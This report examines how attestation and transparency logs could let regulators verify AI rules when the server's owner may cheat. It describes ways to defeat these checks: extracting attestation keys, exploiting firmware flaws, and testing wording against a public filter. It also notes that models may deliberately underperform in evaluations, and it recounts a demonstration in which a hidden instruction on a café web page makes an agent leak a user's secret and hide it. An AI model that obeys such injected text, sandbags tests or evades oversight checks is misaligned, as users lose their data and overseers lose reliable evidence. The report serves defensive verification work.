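Nvidia says its HGX B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight GPUs working together and encrypt the links between them. In the H100 software that Gu and colleagues studied, Nvidia had disabled confidential computing across several GPUs. Each GPU has its own fused key, so a checker has to verify each of the eight. Eight GPUs can run a very large model for users, but training one can take many thousands, and nobody has shown this kind of attestation working across a cluster of that size.

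### What an operator would have to publish

Other companies can now rent much of the hardware and software that PCC uses. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced a preview of confidential Google Cloud machines with a smaller Blackwell GPU and AMD processors. They also released open-source tools that encrypt a prompt until it reaches an attested server, and made Intel's verifier generally available for one of Google's confidential services, so that its customers need not rely on Google's own. These products provide isolation and attestation, but the customer still has to make its software public. For a server with Nvidia GPUs to match a PCC node on Apple's chips, the operator and its suppliers would need to publish the following:

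1. The complete virtual machine image, including the operating system, Nvidia's driver, the CUDA libraries and the program that runs the model. The expected TDX measurements should be in an append-only log.
2. The virtual machine's startup firmware and Intel's TDX module, with a way for outsiders to reproduce their measurements.
3. The GPU's firmware, in a form that inspectors can read. Apple did this for its own startup firmware, so a hash and Nvidia's signature would fall short of the original.
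4. Nvidia's reference values, copied into the log so that nobody can replace one or offer a special version to a single customer.
5. The host's software and its measurements, if users are supposed to rely on the host as they do in PCC.
6. The settings and minimum versions that a relying party should require, such as confidential mode switched on and debugging switched off.
7. The method for tying the CPU and GPU reports together, along with the source code of the program that checks them.
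8. The identities of the chips in the fleet, in a ledger that the relying party can check before it sends any data.
9. Research tools and access to live servers. Apple's original tools run on an ordinary Mac, which can't reproduce the behaviour of an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode.

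## Checking the hardware when its owner may be cheating

The phone's check fails if someone can make the server's hardware sign a false measurement. Apple owns its original PCC servers and guards them on its users' behalf, so it designed its precautions against attackers other than itself, such as spies, thieves and dishonest employees.

A spy has to get past Apple's guards to tamper with a PCC node. Under an AI agreement, the developer suspected of cheating may own the server, employ the technicians and control the building, so it can open the server whenever it likes, practise on spare machines, and be fairly sure that its staff won't report it.

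### How Apple decides that a node is genuine

Apple's checks begin in the factory. Before sealing each server, Apple lists its components and takes high-resolution images of them, then activates a tamper switch. If someone later swaps a part, the server should no longer match the images. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that Apple began shipping the servers from a new facility in Houston in October 2025, after years of having nearly all its servers made abroad. Shipping them straight to Apple's own data centres leaves fewer chances to tamper with them on the way, although a foreign government might not trust an American factory.

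When a server arrives, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company watches. Apple then holds what it calls a ceremony to issue the node's certificate. The audit report by EY (Ernst & Young) describes how it works:

1. Staff confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit, a program that automates the checks because one ceremony may cover thousands of nodes.
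2. The toolkit runs the five checks that each node must pass.
3. Members of three separate Apple teams have to take part.
4. An offline certificate authority signs the certificates.
5. The toolkit also confirms that the authority's signing hardware has issued no certificates outside a ceremony.

The certificate covers keys derived from a secret unique to that node's Secure Enclave, so an attacker can't move it to another machine without extracting the secret. The last step guards against an insider quietly obtaining a certificate for a node that never went through the checks.

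All three teams work for Apple, so the ceremony does little to stop Apple's management from cheating. An AI agreement could use the same procedure but require the developer, the chip maker and the regulator to take part instead. All three would then have to cooperate to issue a false certificate.

### What Apple's auditor examined

Apple publishes an audit report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. EY's staff tested Apple's controls as well as reading about them for the report covering May 2025 to April 2026, which found the controls effective. The toolkit lets an auditor repeat any single check on any node by hand, which a regulator would also want to be able to do.

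The audit did not cover Apple's AI services or physical security at the sites Apple shares with other companies. Apple relies on Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC to control access to those buildings. It expects them to cancel a departing worker's access within 24 hours, review access lists every quarter and keep camera footage for 90 days. EY did not check whether they did any of this. Instead, Apple obtains the three companies' own audit reports each year.

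That division is normal in corporate auditing and does little harm to an iPhone owner. For a regulator, it would leave out the place where a cheating operator is most likely to act. The 90-day limit on footage would also be a nuisance, because Apple can wait 90 days to publish a logged image. By the time inspectors found the copying code in b204, the footage from its first days in service would be disappearing.

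The audit does not cover the version on Nvidia GPUs. Its period ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud, and it describes a system that depends on Apple's own chips. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware shows which machines belong to the fleet, but not whether someone has opened one.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the latest confidential computing from Intel and AMD. The attacker needs physical access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, the attack exposes the keys that sign attestations. It also defeats attestation for Nvidia GPUs, because Nvidia's system depends on a protected virtual machine on the CPU. PCC on Google Cloud uses the same combination of Intel TDX and Nvidia GPUs.

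*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the researchers afterwards forged a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and that it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. A relying party that checked only that result would have accepted the machine.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, the current version of its confidential computing. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, and reported that the software countermeasures the researchers suggested would probably be expensive.

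When a maker calls an attack "out of scope", it promises nothing, although it may still help. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside AMD's threat model. AMD released firmware fixes anyway, starting in December 2025, but declined to do so for the attack in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

The makers' position makes sense for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents a server from Google mostly worries about hackers and careless administrators, and Google has good reasons to keep strangers away from its machines. But researchers behind an earlier attack told SecurityWeek that the people who could get the necessary access include rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement and anyone who tampers with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. An AI developer that owned its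 data centre would already have that access.

Regulators who rely on marketing could easily miss this limit. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide to security products, repeats a digital-asset company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Intel and AMD do not promise this for the technologies that large AI servers use.

### What a leaked key does to the log

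Suppose a developer extracts the attestation key from one of its servers. The developer then starts b204 on a different machine and uses the extracted key to sign a report giving the measurement 7c1e. The relying party checks the signature and finds that the chip maker certified the key. It looks up 7c1e in the log and finds a valid inclusion proof. The witnesses have signed the log, and inspectors have read the image that measures 7c1e and found no problems. The relying party has no reason to reject the report, even though the machine is running b204.

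All of that is correct, and the log still accurately records what the developer published. The only false statement is that this machine is running 7c1e. More witnesses or better code reviews would not expose the lie, because it is about the machine, not the software.

The developer can copy the key to any number of machines, including ones without confidential computing. A relying party might notice if the same chip appeared to be in 500 places at once. PCC is designed to reveal as little as possible about who is talking to which node, which makes such comparisons harder. But a regulator has no reason to hide a chip's identity and could require every report to include it.

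In PCC, target diffusion limits how many requests a fake node would receive. It gives no protection when a regulator inspects a developer, because the developer decides which machine handles the regulator's requests.

Withdrawing the chip's certificate would stop the fraud, since relying parties could then reject anything the key signed. But someone first has to discover that the key was extracted, and a company that extracted its own key will not want to report it, as a company robbed by an intruder would.

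A leak of the chip maker's certificate-signing key would be much worse than a leak from one chip, because whoever held that key could issue certificates for fake chips. The maker could withdraw its root certificate, but every honest machine with its chips would then fail attestation too. Chip makers could limit this danger by publishing each certificate they issue in a transparency log, as website certificate authorities do, so that a certificate for an unknown chip would stand out.

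### Firmware flaws, and attestations from before the fix

A dishonest host does not always need to open the machine. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for 2026 list flaws in both Intel's and AMD's technologies that someone in control of the host software might have used:

| Date | Technology | What the flaws could allow | Google's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Intel TDX | Leaking information, gaining extra privileges or stopping the service | High |
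| 14 April | AMD SEV-SNP | Writing into a virtual machine's protected memory | Medium |
| 14 April | AMD SEV-SNP | Changing startup and memory settings to undermine confidentiality and integrity | Medium |
| 11 August | Intel TDX | Bypassing attestation checks, reading restricted registers or decrypting protected memory | High |

The third row appears to be a flaw called Fabricked. Tom's Hardware reports that the flaw let a malicious host gain full access to protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time and required no physical access. Google's medium rating may be fair for its own customers, but a regulator would probably give top priority to any flaw that allows forged attestations.

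Google found some of the TDX flaws while reviewing the technology with Intel. CRN's *Intel*, a trade-press article on that review, quotes Google's researchers as saying that the worst flaw would have let an untrusted operator "completely compromise" TDX's guarantees. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* concedes that no product can be absolutely secure and argues that a product becomes stronger when more people examine it. Google reported what it found because it wanted TDX to work. A developer hoping to evade an agreement could study the same hardware but would have good reason to keep any flaws it found secret.

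Once somebody does report a flaw, the repair goes roughly like this:

1. The chip maker fixes the firmware and gives it a higher version number.
2. The operator installs the new version.
3. The relying party raises the minimum version that it will accept, so servers with older firmware fail the check.

Google disclosed a flaw in AMD processors in February 2025 and published the minimum versions that contained the fix, including 24 for the SEV-SNP firmware and 219 for the processor's microcode. Customers could look for those numbers in their attestation reports. Google also told them they didn't need to do anything, because it had already updated its servers. That's convenient for someone who trusts Google, but a regulator should check the version numbers itself.

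A host that can bypass attestation may also be able to falsify the version number. Some chips reduce this risk by deriving a different signing key for each firmware version, so that old firmware cannot sign a report as if it were new. The parties to an agreement should prefer chips that do this.

Updating the firmware doesn't make a server's earlier attestations more reliable. Suppose a server with the flawed TDX firmware reported 7c1e in July 2026. The signature still verifies in December, but the regulator now knows that the host might have been able to bypass the attestation checks. The report therefore shows only that either the server was running 7c1e or its host had found one of the flaws. This was also true in July, although nobody outside knew about the problem then.

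The August bulletin covers every Google confidential virtual machine that uses TDX and does not mention PCC. Apple's version on Google Cloud was handling requests by June, so its first weeks may fall within the same doubtful period. Apple publishes and measures the host software, which gives some protection because an attacker would have had to take over that software before exploiting TDX.

A regulator should therefore keep the firmware versions with every attestation report it receives. When a flaw is discovered, the regulator can list the affected reports and decide which ones matter enough to confirm in another way. Reports are in doubt from the date the operator installed the flawed firmware, which may be years before the bulletin that discloses the flaw.

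Updates can also make machines fail attestation when their owner isn't cheating. Google Cloud warned in October 2025 that new AMD firmware had changed the format of attestation reports, which could break older checking programs. A few months earlier, the newest releases of two Linux systems could not attest at all on Google Cloud's AMD and Intel machines. An agreement would need to give the operator a short, fixed time to explain a failure, because without a deadline a developer could blame every missing attestation on an update.

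### When the cryptography ages

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

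We can't tell from the statement whether the affected algorithms include those that sign attestations. But any signature algorithm may eventually weaken, and that would be much less of a problem for a log than for a chip.

A log's operator and witnesses can create keys for a newer signature algorithm and sign the current root again, and a software update can make phones require the new signatures. They should do this before anyone can forge the old signatures. After that, a forger could backdate a false root, and nobody could tell it from a real one by its signature alone. If the hash function were the weak part, the operator could build a new tree from the same entries, and anyone with copies of the entries could check that none were missing.

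A GPU's fused key is harder to replace. New firmware might give the GPU a more modern attestation key, but the fused key would still have to certify it using the old algorithm. Someone who could forge the fused key's signature could certify an attestation key of their own. They could then imitate any chip whose public key they knew, and a tamper switch would not detect this because they would not need to open a server.

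The US National Security Agency (NSA) raised this problem three days before the joint statement. In its release, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the agency warns that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Buyers who ignore this may later have to replace the hardware. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the same warning about equipment on sale today.

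New national security systems bought by the US government must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An AI agreement could set a similar condition for any chip whose attestations it accepts. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies which older standards need replacing and what should replace them, so negotiators would not have to draw up their own list.

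The new algorithms may also weaken over time. Otto reports that Anthropic had separately found a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the method did not break either of them in practice, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses in their joint statement, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a single new algorithm fused into every chip. A chip could hold two keys based on different mathematics, and relying parties could require a signature from each.

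If a regulator keeps attestation reports for ten years and the signature algorithm is then broken, an operator could claim that an incriminating report was forged. The regulator can guard against this by adding a hash of each report to a witnessed log on the day it arrives. The regulator could later use the log to show that the report existed before anyone could have forged it.

### What each remedy would add

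Tamper evidence makes physical access leave a trace. Apple does this for PCC with factory images of the hardware and a tamper switch, and the cost per server is probably small compared with the price of AI hardware. When the owner is suspect, the regulator or another outside party must instead hold the images and inspect the switches, because a developer that kept its own records could replace both a part and its image. Tamper evidence does not help against firmware flaws or forged signatures, since neither requires anyone to open the case.

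Inspectors can look for that evidence during site visits. An inspector can also choose a server, send it a fresh nonce, and check that the reply comes from the chip in front of her, provided she stops the server from forwarding the nonce to another machine. This would expose a server relying on a key stolen from elsewhere, which no check over the internet could do reliably. But the visits are intrusive, and developers will worry about their secrets. Visits also work poorly if the developer has a week's notice to put everything back.

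Random selection makes visits affordable. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers and the inspector examines some of them without warning. If she can recognise a bad server when she sees one, her chances of finding at least one are:

| Bad servers | Chance if she examines 100 | Chance if she examines 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 64% | 95% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Every server that presents false attestations counts as bad, not just the one whose key the developer extracted, so a large secret training run would be hard to hide at a declared site. Ten servers running a forbidden model would have a good chance of escaping detection on any one visit, but if inspectors examined 100 servers each month, they would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the ten within a year.

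Apple's two independent roots of trust guard against problems at one vendor, including pressure from its government. They add much less protection against the server's owner, who can tamper with both chips if they sit in the same server. TEE.fail worked on Intel's and AMD's technologies with the same kind of access and defeated Nvidia's attestation along with them, so using several vendors does not guarantee that the owner faces several separate obstacles. The second root would add more protection in a sealed device that the regulator supplied and inspected.

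If a regulator could adopt only some of these measures, it should probably start with random unannounced visits, checked against factory records that it holds itself, because these address the physical access that chip makers leave out of scope. Minimum firmware versions cost almost nothing and should be required from the start. The regulator could then require two roots of trust, preferably from different vendors and with different signature algorithms. Over time, buyers could press Intel, AMD and Nvidia to design chips that resist tampering by their owners. Governments that made this a condition of approving AI hardware would have more influence than a cloud customer, but chips take years to design, and the servers that developers are installing now will remain in use in the meantime.

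## Turning an AI rule into something a log and an attestation can show

An attestation can show that a particular program is running on a machine, and that program can report which files it used. Most AI rules are about other things, such as whether a model is dangerous or who may use it. To enforce a rule the way Apple enforces its privacy promises, a regulator has to rewrite it as a claim about software and then decide how much of the original rule that claim covers.

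### Rules that fit and rules that don't

Hardware can support only claims about which program ran, what went into it and what came out. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines the properties of AI models in these terms. For example, hardware could support the claim "The agreed test ran on these weights and gave a score of 82", but not "This model is safe", which names no program or output. A regulator could choose a test and treat a good score as evidence of safety, but people would still have to judge whether the test measured safety, because the attestation would back up only the score.

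| Rule as a legislator might write it | Claim that an attestation could support | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must block dangerous requests | Every reply from this server passed through the approved filter | Whether the filter recognises dangerous requests |
| The developer must test a model before release | The agreed test ran on these weights and gave this score | Whether the test measures the danger |
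| The developer must train only on lawful data | This training run used only the records in this dataset | Whether the developer obtained the records lawfully |
| The provider must not secretly share customers' data | No customer data left this server without a log entry | Whether each disclosure was justified |
| The model must be safe | None, until someone specifies a test or a safeguard | What "safe" means |

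Rules that forbid something outright are especially hard to verify with a log and attestations. A ban on training models above a certain size applies to every machine the developer owns, including any it hasn't declared, so attestations from declared servers can't show that the developer has complied.

A hash only identifies a program (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*), so several research prototypes tie it to more useful information, such as a test score or evidence that a filter ran.

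### A test score tied to a set of weights

Outside testing of a secret model involves an awkward exchange. The developer won't hand over the weights, and the auditor won't hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have both sides send their files to a TEE that neither can look into:

1. The TEE starts from a published image, creates a key pair, and attests to the image and the public key together.
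2. The developer checks the attestation and sends its weights in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
4. The TEE signs an attestation that links the hashes of the weights, test program and questions to the score, and publishes it in a transparency log.
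5. Later, a server in another TEE hashes the weights it loads and stops if they don't match the tested ones. It sends the customer an attestation linking each reply to the score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines without GPUs. The researchers had to quantize the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks to compare the enclave with an ordinary CPU server and with an Nvidia L40S GPU running the model at higher precision.

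| | Enclave | CPU server, same number of cores | Nvidia L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of using a GPU, is for an ordinary CPU server. The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU, mostly because it had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be perhaps five times on confidential GPUs. Nvidia's own tests on its newer servers found losses below 8%, so the overhead could be much lower.

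The quantized model got 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% of the multiple-choice questions right in three CPU set-ups. The scores differed mainly because the model picks its words partly at random, so a developer could run the test many times and publish only the best result. Imamura warns of the same problem and recommends that whoever relies on the results should prescribe the test settings in advance. A regulator could also require a log entry at the start of every run, so that abandoned runs would be visible.

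Quantization creates another gap. In the design, the TEE can attest that it made the quantized model from the full one, and the developer can offer the quantized model's score as an approximation of the full model's. But the two models' scores on the multiple-choice questions differed by 7.5 percentage points. A rule should require testing the exact weights that customers will use.

Even a correctly measured score can mislead because, as Schnabl and colleagues mention, models may intentionally underperform in evaluations. If a model hid a dangerous ability during the test, the attestation would still be valid.

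PAL\*M applies the approach to the kind of hardware that PCC now uses, an Intel CPU with TDX and an Nvidia H100. It covers fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and chat sessions, and adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. A training dataset can exceed 800 GB, which is too large for protected memory, so the server reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. An ordinary hash would change with that order, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the server reads it and combines the hashes in a way that ignores order. The same records therefore always give the same measurement, and an attestation can show that training on a particular dataset turned one set of weights into another.

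Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope, including those that target the memory connection, such as TEE.fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that TEEs suit limited checks on single GPUs better than entire frontier training runs. Nvidia has since extended protection to eight GPUs together, but a training cluster is far larger. Safety tests and small fine-tuning runs are therefore the most realistic candidates for verification for now.

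### Evidence that a filter ran before a reply

Unlike a test, which happens once, a filter has to work on every request. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who uses someone else's AI agent and wants evidence that the advertised filter is switched on.

In this system, the filter and the wrapper program around it are public. When the TEE starts, it measures the filter and the wrapper, then loads the developer's agent, which stays secret. All of the agent's inputs and outputs go through the wrapper. For each reply, the TEE signs an attestation containing the measurement and a hash of the prompt and reply. The customer works out the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the one in the attestation.

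The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. They tested two filters: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web. Like Schnabl and colleagues, they used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

| Task | Time without a TEE | Time with a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
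| Writing the reply in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Writing the reply in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a typical small server that could run OpenClaw without a TEE, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory, but the difference was only 18 cents an hour. The researchers altered the filter's code in ten trials, and the attestation and the reply in 100 trials each, and the check caught every change.

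The filter was much less reliable than the evidence that it ran. Llama Guard recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. At that rate, about 460 of every 1,000 unsafe messages would get through, each with a valid attestation. A dishonest developer could get more through by testing messages on its own copy of the public filter until it found wording that always passed. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

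In their test, the wrapper ran inside the enclave but called GPT-5.1 and the Llama Guard filter over the internet. The attestation could show which service the wrapper called, but not which weights that service used. A regulator should therefore require the filter and the model to run on attested hardware too.

### Proposals and prototypes that use a log

In a June 2026 post, Gloria Z, a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme, proposes something like PCC for AI rules, though the post does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views. Attested software would record the computing power used in each run and regularly add a summary to a transparency log. All requests would pass through safety classifiers, and another private system would review the flagged ones. An auditor could request attestations from every server without seeing any user's data.

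Gloria Z distinguishes between whether a developer's declarations about its work are accurate, whether the declared work follows the rules, and whether the declarations are complete. Logs and attestations can help an auditor check the first two. Completeness is much harder to show, because even an attested machine could be running a second virtual machine with no filter.

RAND's guide to security products lists Attestable Audits as further reading but doesn't propose a log. It warns that AICert, an open-source tool for tracing how a developer trained a model, was still under development in August 2025 and not ready for production.

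*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) gives a working example on an Nvidia GPU. It describes CORDE, a system for AI agents that handle private data. An agent often has to send some of that data to a search engine or another service. CORDE allows this only after a log has recorded exactly what the agent will send, to whom and why.

In one demonstration, a user told the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address without mentioning it. The agent sent the secret and told the user only the opening hours. CORDE did not stop the leak, but the log contained the outgoing message, so the user could discover the leak. Recording these messages added 0.44% to the time the agent took to complete a standard set of tasks on an H100 in Microsoft's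 cloud.

CORDE's log runs in its own TEE, which prevents the provider from deleting entries. But the provider could still create a split view by running two genuine logs, because both would pass attestation. To prevent this, each log creates a unique key pair inside its TEE. The agent's server sends the user its log's key, and the user accepts records only from the log with that key.

This protects users without needing witnesses, but the log and the server it is supposed to expose rely on the same hardware. An operator that extracted the chips' attestation keys could fake both. Shiina and colleagues assume secure hardware and a provider that won't cheat in ways users could notice. A regulator dealing with a less cautious provider could keep CORDE's method of linking the server to one log and add independent witnesses.

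### A worked example: serving a model behind an approved filter

Suppose that from 1 March 2027 a regulator requires a developer to serve a certain model only behind an approved filter. The customers are companies that use the model over the internet, and the servers have Intel CPUs with TDX and Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. The regulator could restate the rule like this:

*Every prompt to, and reply from, a declared server holding weights c41b passes through filter 3a9d with the approved settings. The server withholds anything that the filter blocks or fails to check.*

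The words "fails to check" matter because filters sometimes crash or take too long, and a developer that wanted to keep its service running might write software that sends the reply anyway. The restated rule also applies only to declared servers, since an attestation can't cover the others.

The developer puts the following entry in a witnessed log before it starts the service. The hashes and dates are invented.

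| Field | Example | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Type of entry | Filtered model service | Stops the developer from reusing an entry logged for another purpose |
| Service and developer | Service A, Developer X | Shows who is responsible |
| Version of the rule | Filter rule, version 2 | Shows which requirements applied |
| Server image | 58f2 | Covers the operating system, Nvidia driver, model server and the program that applies the filter |
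| Model weights | c41b | Identifies the model |
| Filter | 3a9d | Identifies the filter's code and weights |
| Settings | e07a | Covers the blocking threshold, with bypass and debugging modes off |
| Hardware requirements | Minimum firmware versions, GPU in confidential mode | Excludes machines with known flaws |
| Test results | Hashes of the attested reports | Links the model and filter to their scores |
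| Approval | Inspector's signature | Shows that someone examined this release |
| Valid dates | 1 March to 31 August 2027 | Forces a fresh review and makes old releases expire |

When a server starts, the CPU measures the image 58f2. Software in the image then hashes the model weights, filter and settings, and adds the results to a TDX register before the server accepts any requests. The software must hash the weights in the exact form that the GPU will use. In the MIRI fellowship post, Gloria Z warns that two quite different models could get the same hash, even with a sound hash function, if the weights are hashed too early in the loading process or the order of the values isn't specified.

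A customer's software then makes this check:

1. It sends the server a fresh nonce and receives the CPU report, the GPU's attestation result, the log entry with its inclusion proof, and a root signed by the witnesses.
2. It checks the signatures, nonce, firmware versions and GPU mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU derives its attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key.
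3. It compares the four measurements (58f2, c41b, 3a9d and e07a) with the log entry.
4. It confirms that the entry is in the log, has enough witness signatures, carries the inspector's approval and has not expired.
5. It encrypts the prompt with the key in the CPU report and sends it.

If any part of the check fails, the software sends nothing to that server. What happens next should depend on the fault:

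| Fault | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The image isn't in the log | The developer is running secret software or has released an update too early | The customer's software forwards the signed report to the regulator, and the developer has 24 hours to explain |
| The weights don't match the entry | The developer has updated the model without logging it | The developer withdraws the model until it has passed the required tests |
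| The settings don't match | Someone has weakened the filter or switched on a bypass | The regulator inspects the server and finds out how long it ran that way |
| The firmware is old or the GPU is in the wrong mode | Staff have missed an update or made a mistake | The customer uses another server, and the regulator looks for repeated failures |
| The root lacks witness signatures | There is a network fault or a false version of the log | The customer's software tries again and then sends the root to the witnesses |

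The regulator should pair the rule with a minimum test score, because a customer's software can't confirm that a filter works. Llama Guard's result suggests that without a minimum score, an approved filter could run and still let through almost half of the dangerous requests.

### Failures in services that already work this way

Several small companies already sell AI services with attestation on Nvidia GPUs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes failures at three of them that would also have undermined the filter rule.

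An attacker got into a Phala server running in a developer's bypass mode. The trusted execution environment (TEE) should have stopped the attack, but Phala wasn't using it properly. The log entry therefore has to cover the server's settings, and the customer's software has to reject any server with bypass mode on.

At NEAR AI, the flaw was inside the attested software. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, has a route for updating the weights, and a weakness in that route allowed an intruder to run code. NEAR AI had not set the administrator password that should have protected the route. A bug in its own proxy let an outside request through, and an attacker ran malicious code in early November. Even without the weakness, a route for changing weights could let a developer replace the model after attestation. An inspector should check that the image has no such route, or that the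 server must attest again after using it.

Another company, teemoon, had noticed the missing password in August during a volunteer review. In September it noted that only the proxy kept outsiders from reaching the route, but it missed the two flaws that the attacker used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 audit of a component that several of the services share.

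Venice resells access to attested servers. Its customers' software sends the attested server a key for encrypting the reply, but the key is outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites everything outside that part, so an insider could substitute another key and read the reply. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed this flaw. The customer's software in the worked example should therefore put the reply key inside the encrypted prompt.

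### What the developer learns when the filter blocks something

If a filter works in complete secrecy, the developer can't spot a customer who tries a hundred dangerous requests, but if the server sends the developer every blocked prompt, customers lose their privacy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) described two companies' approaches. Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse without keeping customers' data.

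According to OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention*, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. A regulator could add this to the filter rule by allowing only the category and severity to leave the server, and a log like CORDE's could record each alert. This still leaves practical problems, including the appeals, incidents and software updates that Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. To appeal, a customer who thinks the filter was wrong has to show somebody the blocked prompt.

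### How much the developer can keep secret

Apple can publish its server images because it doesn't sell that software. An AI developer's weights may be its most valuable asset, and its training code may help competitors catch up. But the operating system and the program that applies the filter reveal little about the model, so the developer could publish them as Apple does. It has three options for the rest.

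| Approach | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only hashes | The model or program in use is the same one as before | What the model or program does |
| Publish a small checking program | The secret files passed particular checks | Anything the checks don't cover |
| Give vetted inspectors private access | The inspectors' judgement of the secret files | To everyone else, that the inspectors are competent and independent |

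Hashes on their own are useful when somebody has already examined the files. If an inspector approved weights with the hash c41b in February, a matching hash in June shows that the developer hasn't replaced them. Without that earlier inspection, customers would learn only that the developer is running some fixed model.

Imamura's design uses two public programs to check a developer's secret code without revealing it to anyone else. One TEE runs a building program, which turns the source code into a binary and attests to the hashes of both. Another TEE runs an auditing program on the source code and attests to the results. The customer confirms that both attestations contain the same source hash and that the server is running the binary the builder produced. The build doesn't have to be reproducible.

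The approach also works for weights. Imamura suggests an open-source server that measures the secret weights, with a separate attestation giving their score on, say, a test of resistance to malicious instructions. His prototype runs inside an Intel SGX enclave, an older type of TEE, and only checks a Python script's syntax and scans it for common security mistakes. It produces the audit certificate but doesn't demonstrate the rest of the chain.

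The public programs, including the compiler, have to be trustworthy too, and the developer shouldn't host the machine that runs them. Imamura notes that the TEE.fail attack requires equipment that costs less than $1,000, so a developer with physical access might forge a good result. He recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with no interest in helping either side.

Private inspection can address questions that no automatic check can answer, such as whether a filter has an obvious gap. OpenAI began a version of this in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the outside groups evaluating the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The company's protocols cover a secure on-site environment, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

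As with reviews of server software, inspectors should sign the hashes of the files they examined, so that customers' software can compare those hashes with the server's attestation.

For the worked example, the developer could combine the three approaches. It would publish the server image, including the program that applies the filter, but only the hash of the model weights. Publishing the filter's weights would help people find ways around it, so the developer could keep them secret, let inspectors examine them, and use an attested test with secret questions to measure how often the filter fails. The public would then depend on the inspectors and the test to know that the filter is good, but could check for itself that the server uses it.

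### Who could refuse, as Apple's devices do

The phone gives Apple's log its force by refusing to send data to an unlogged server. An AI rule needs a party that can withhold something the developer wants or needs:

| Party | What it can withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' software | Prompts and payment | Some customers would prefer a model without the filter |
| A service that releases keys | Access to encrypted weights | The developer may have an unencrypted copy |
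| The cloud provider | Machines, power and network connections | It has no such power over a developer with its own data centre |
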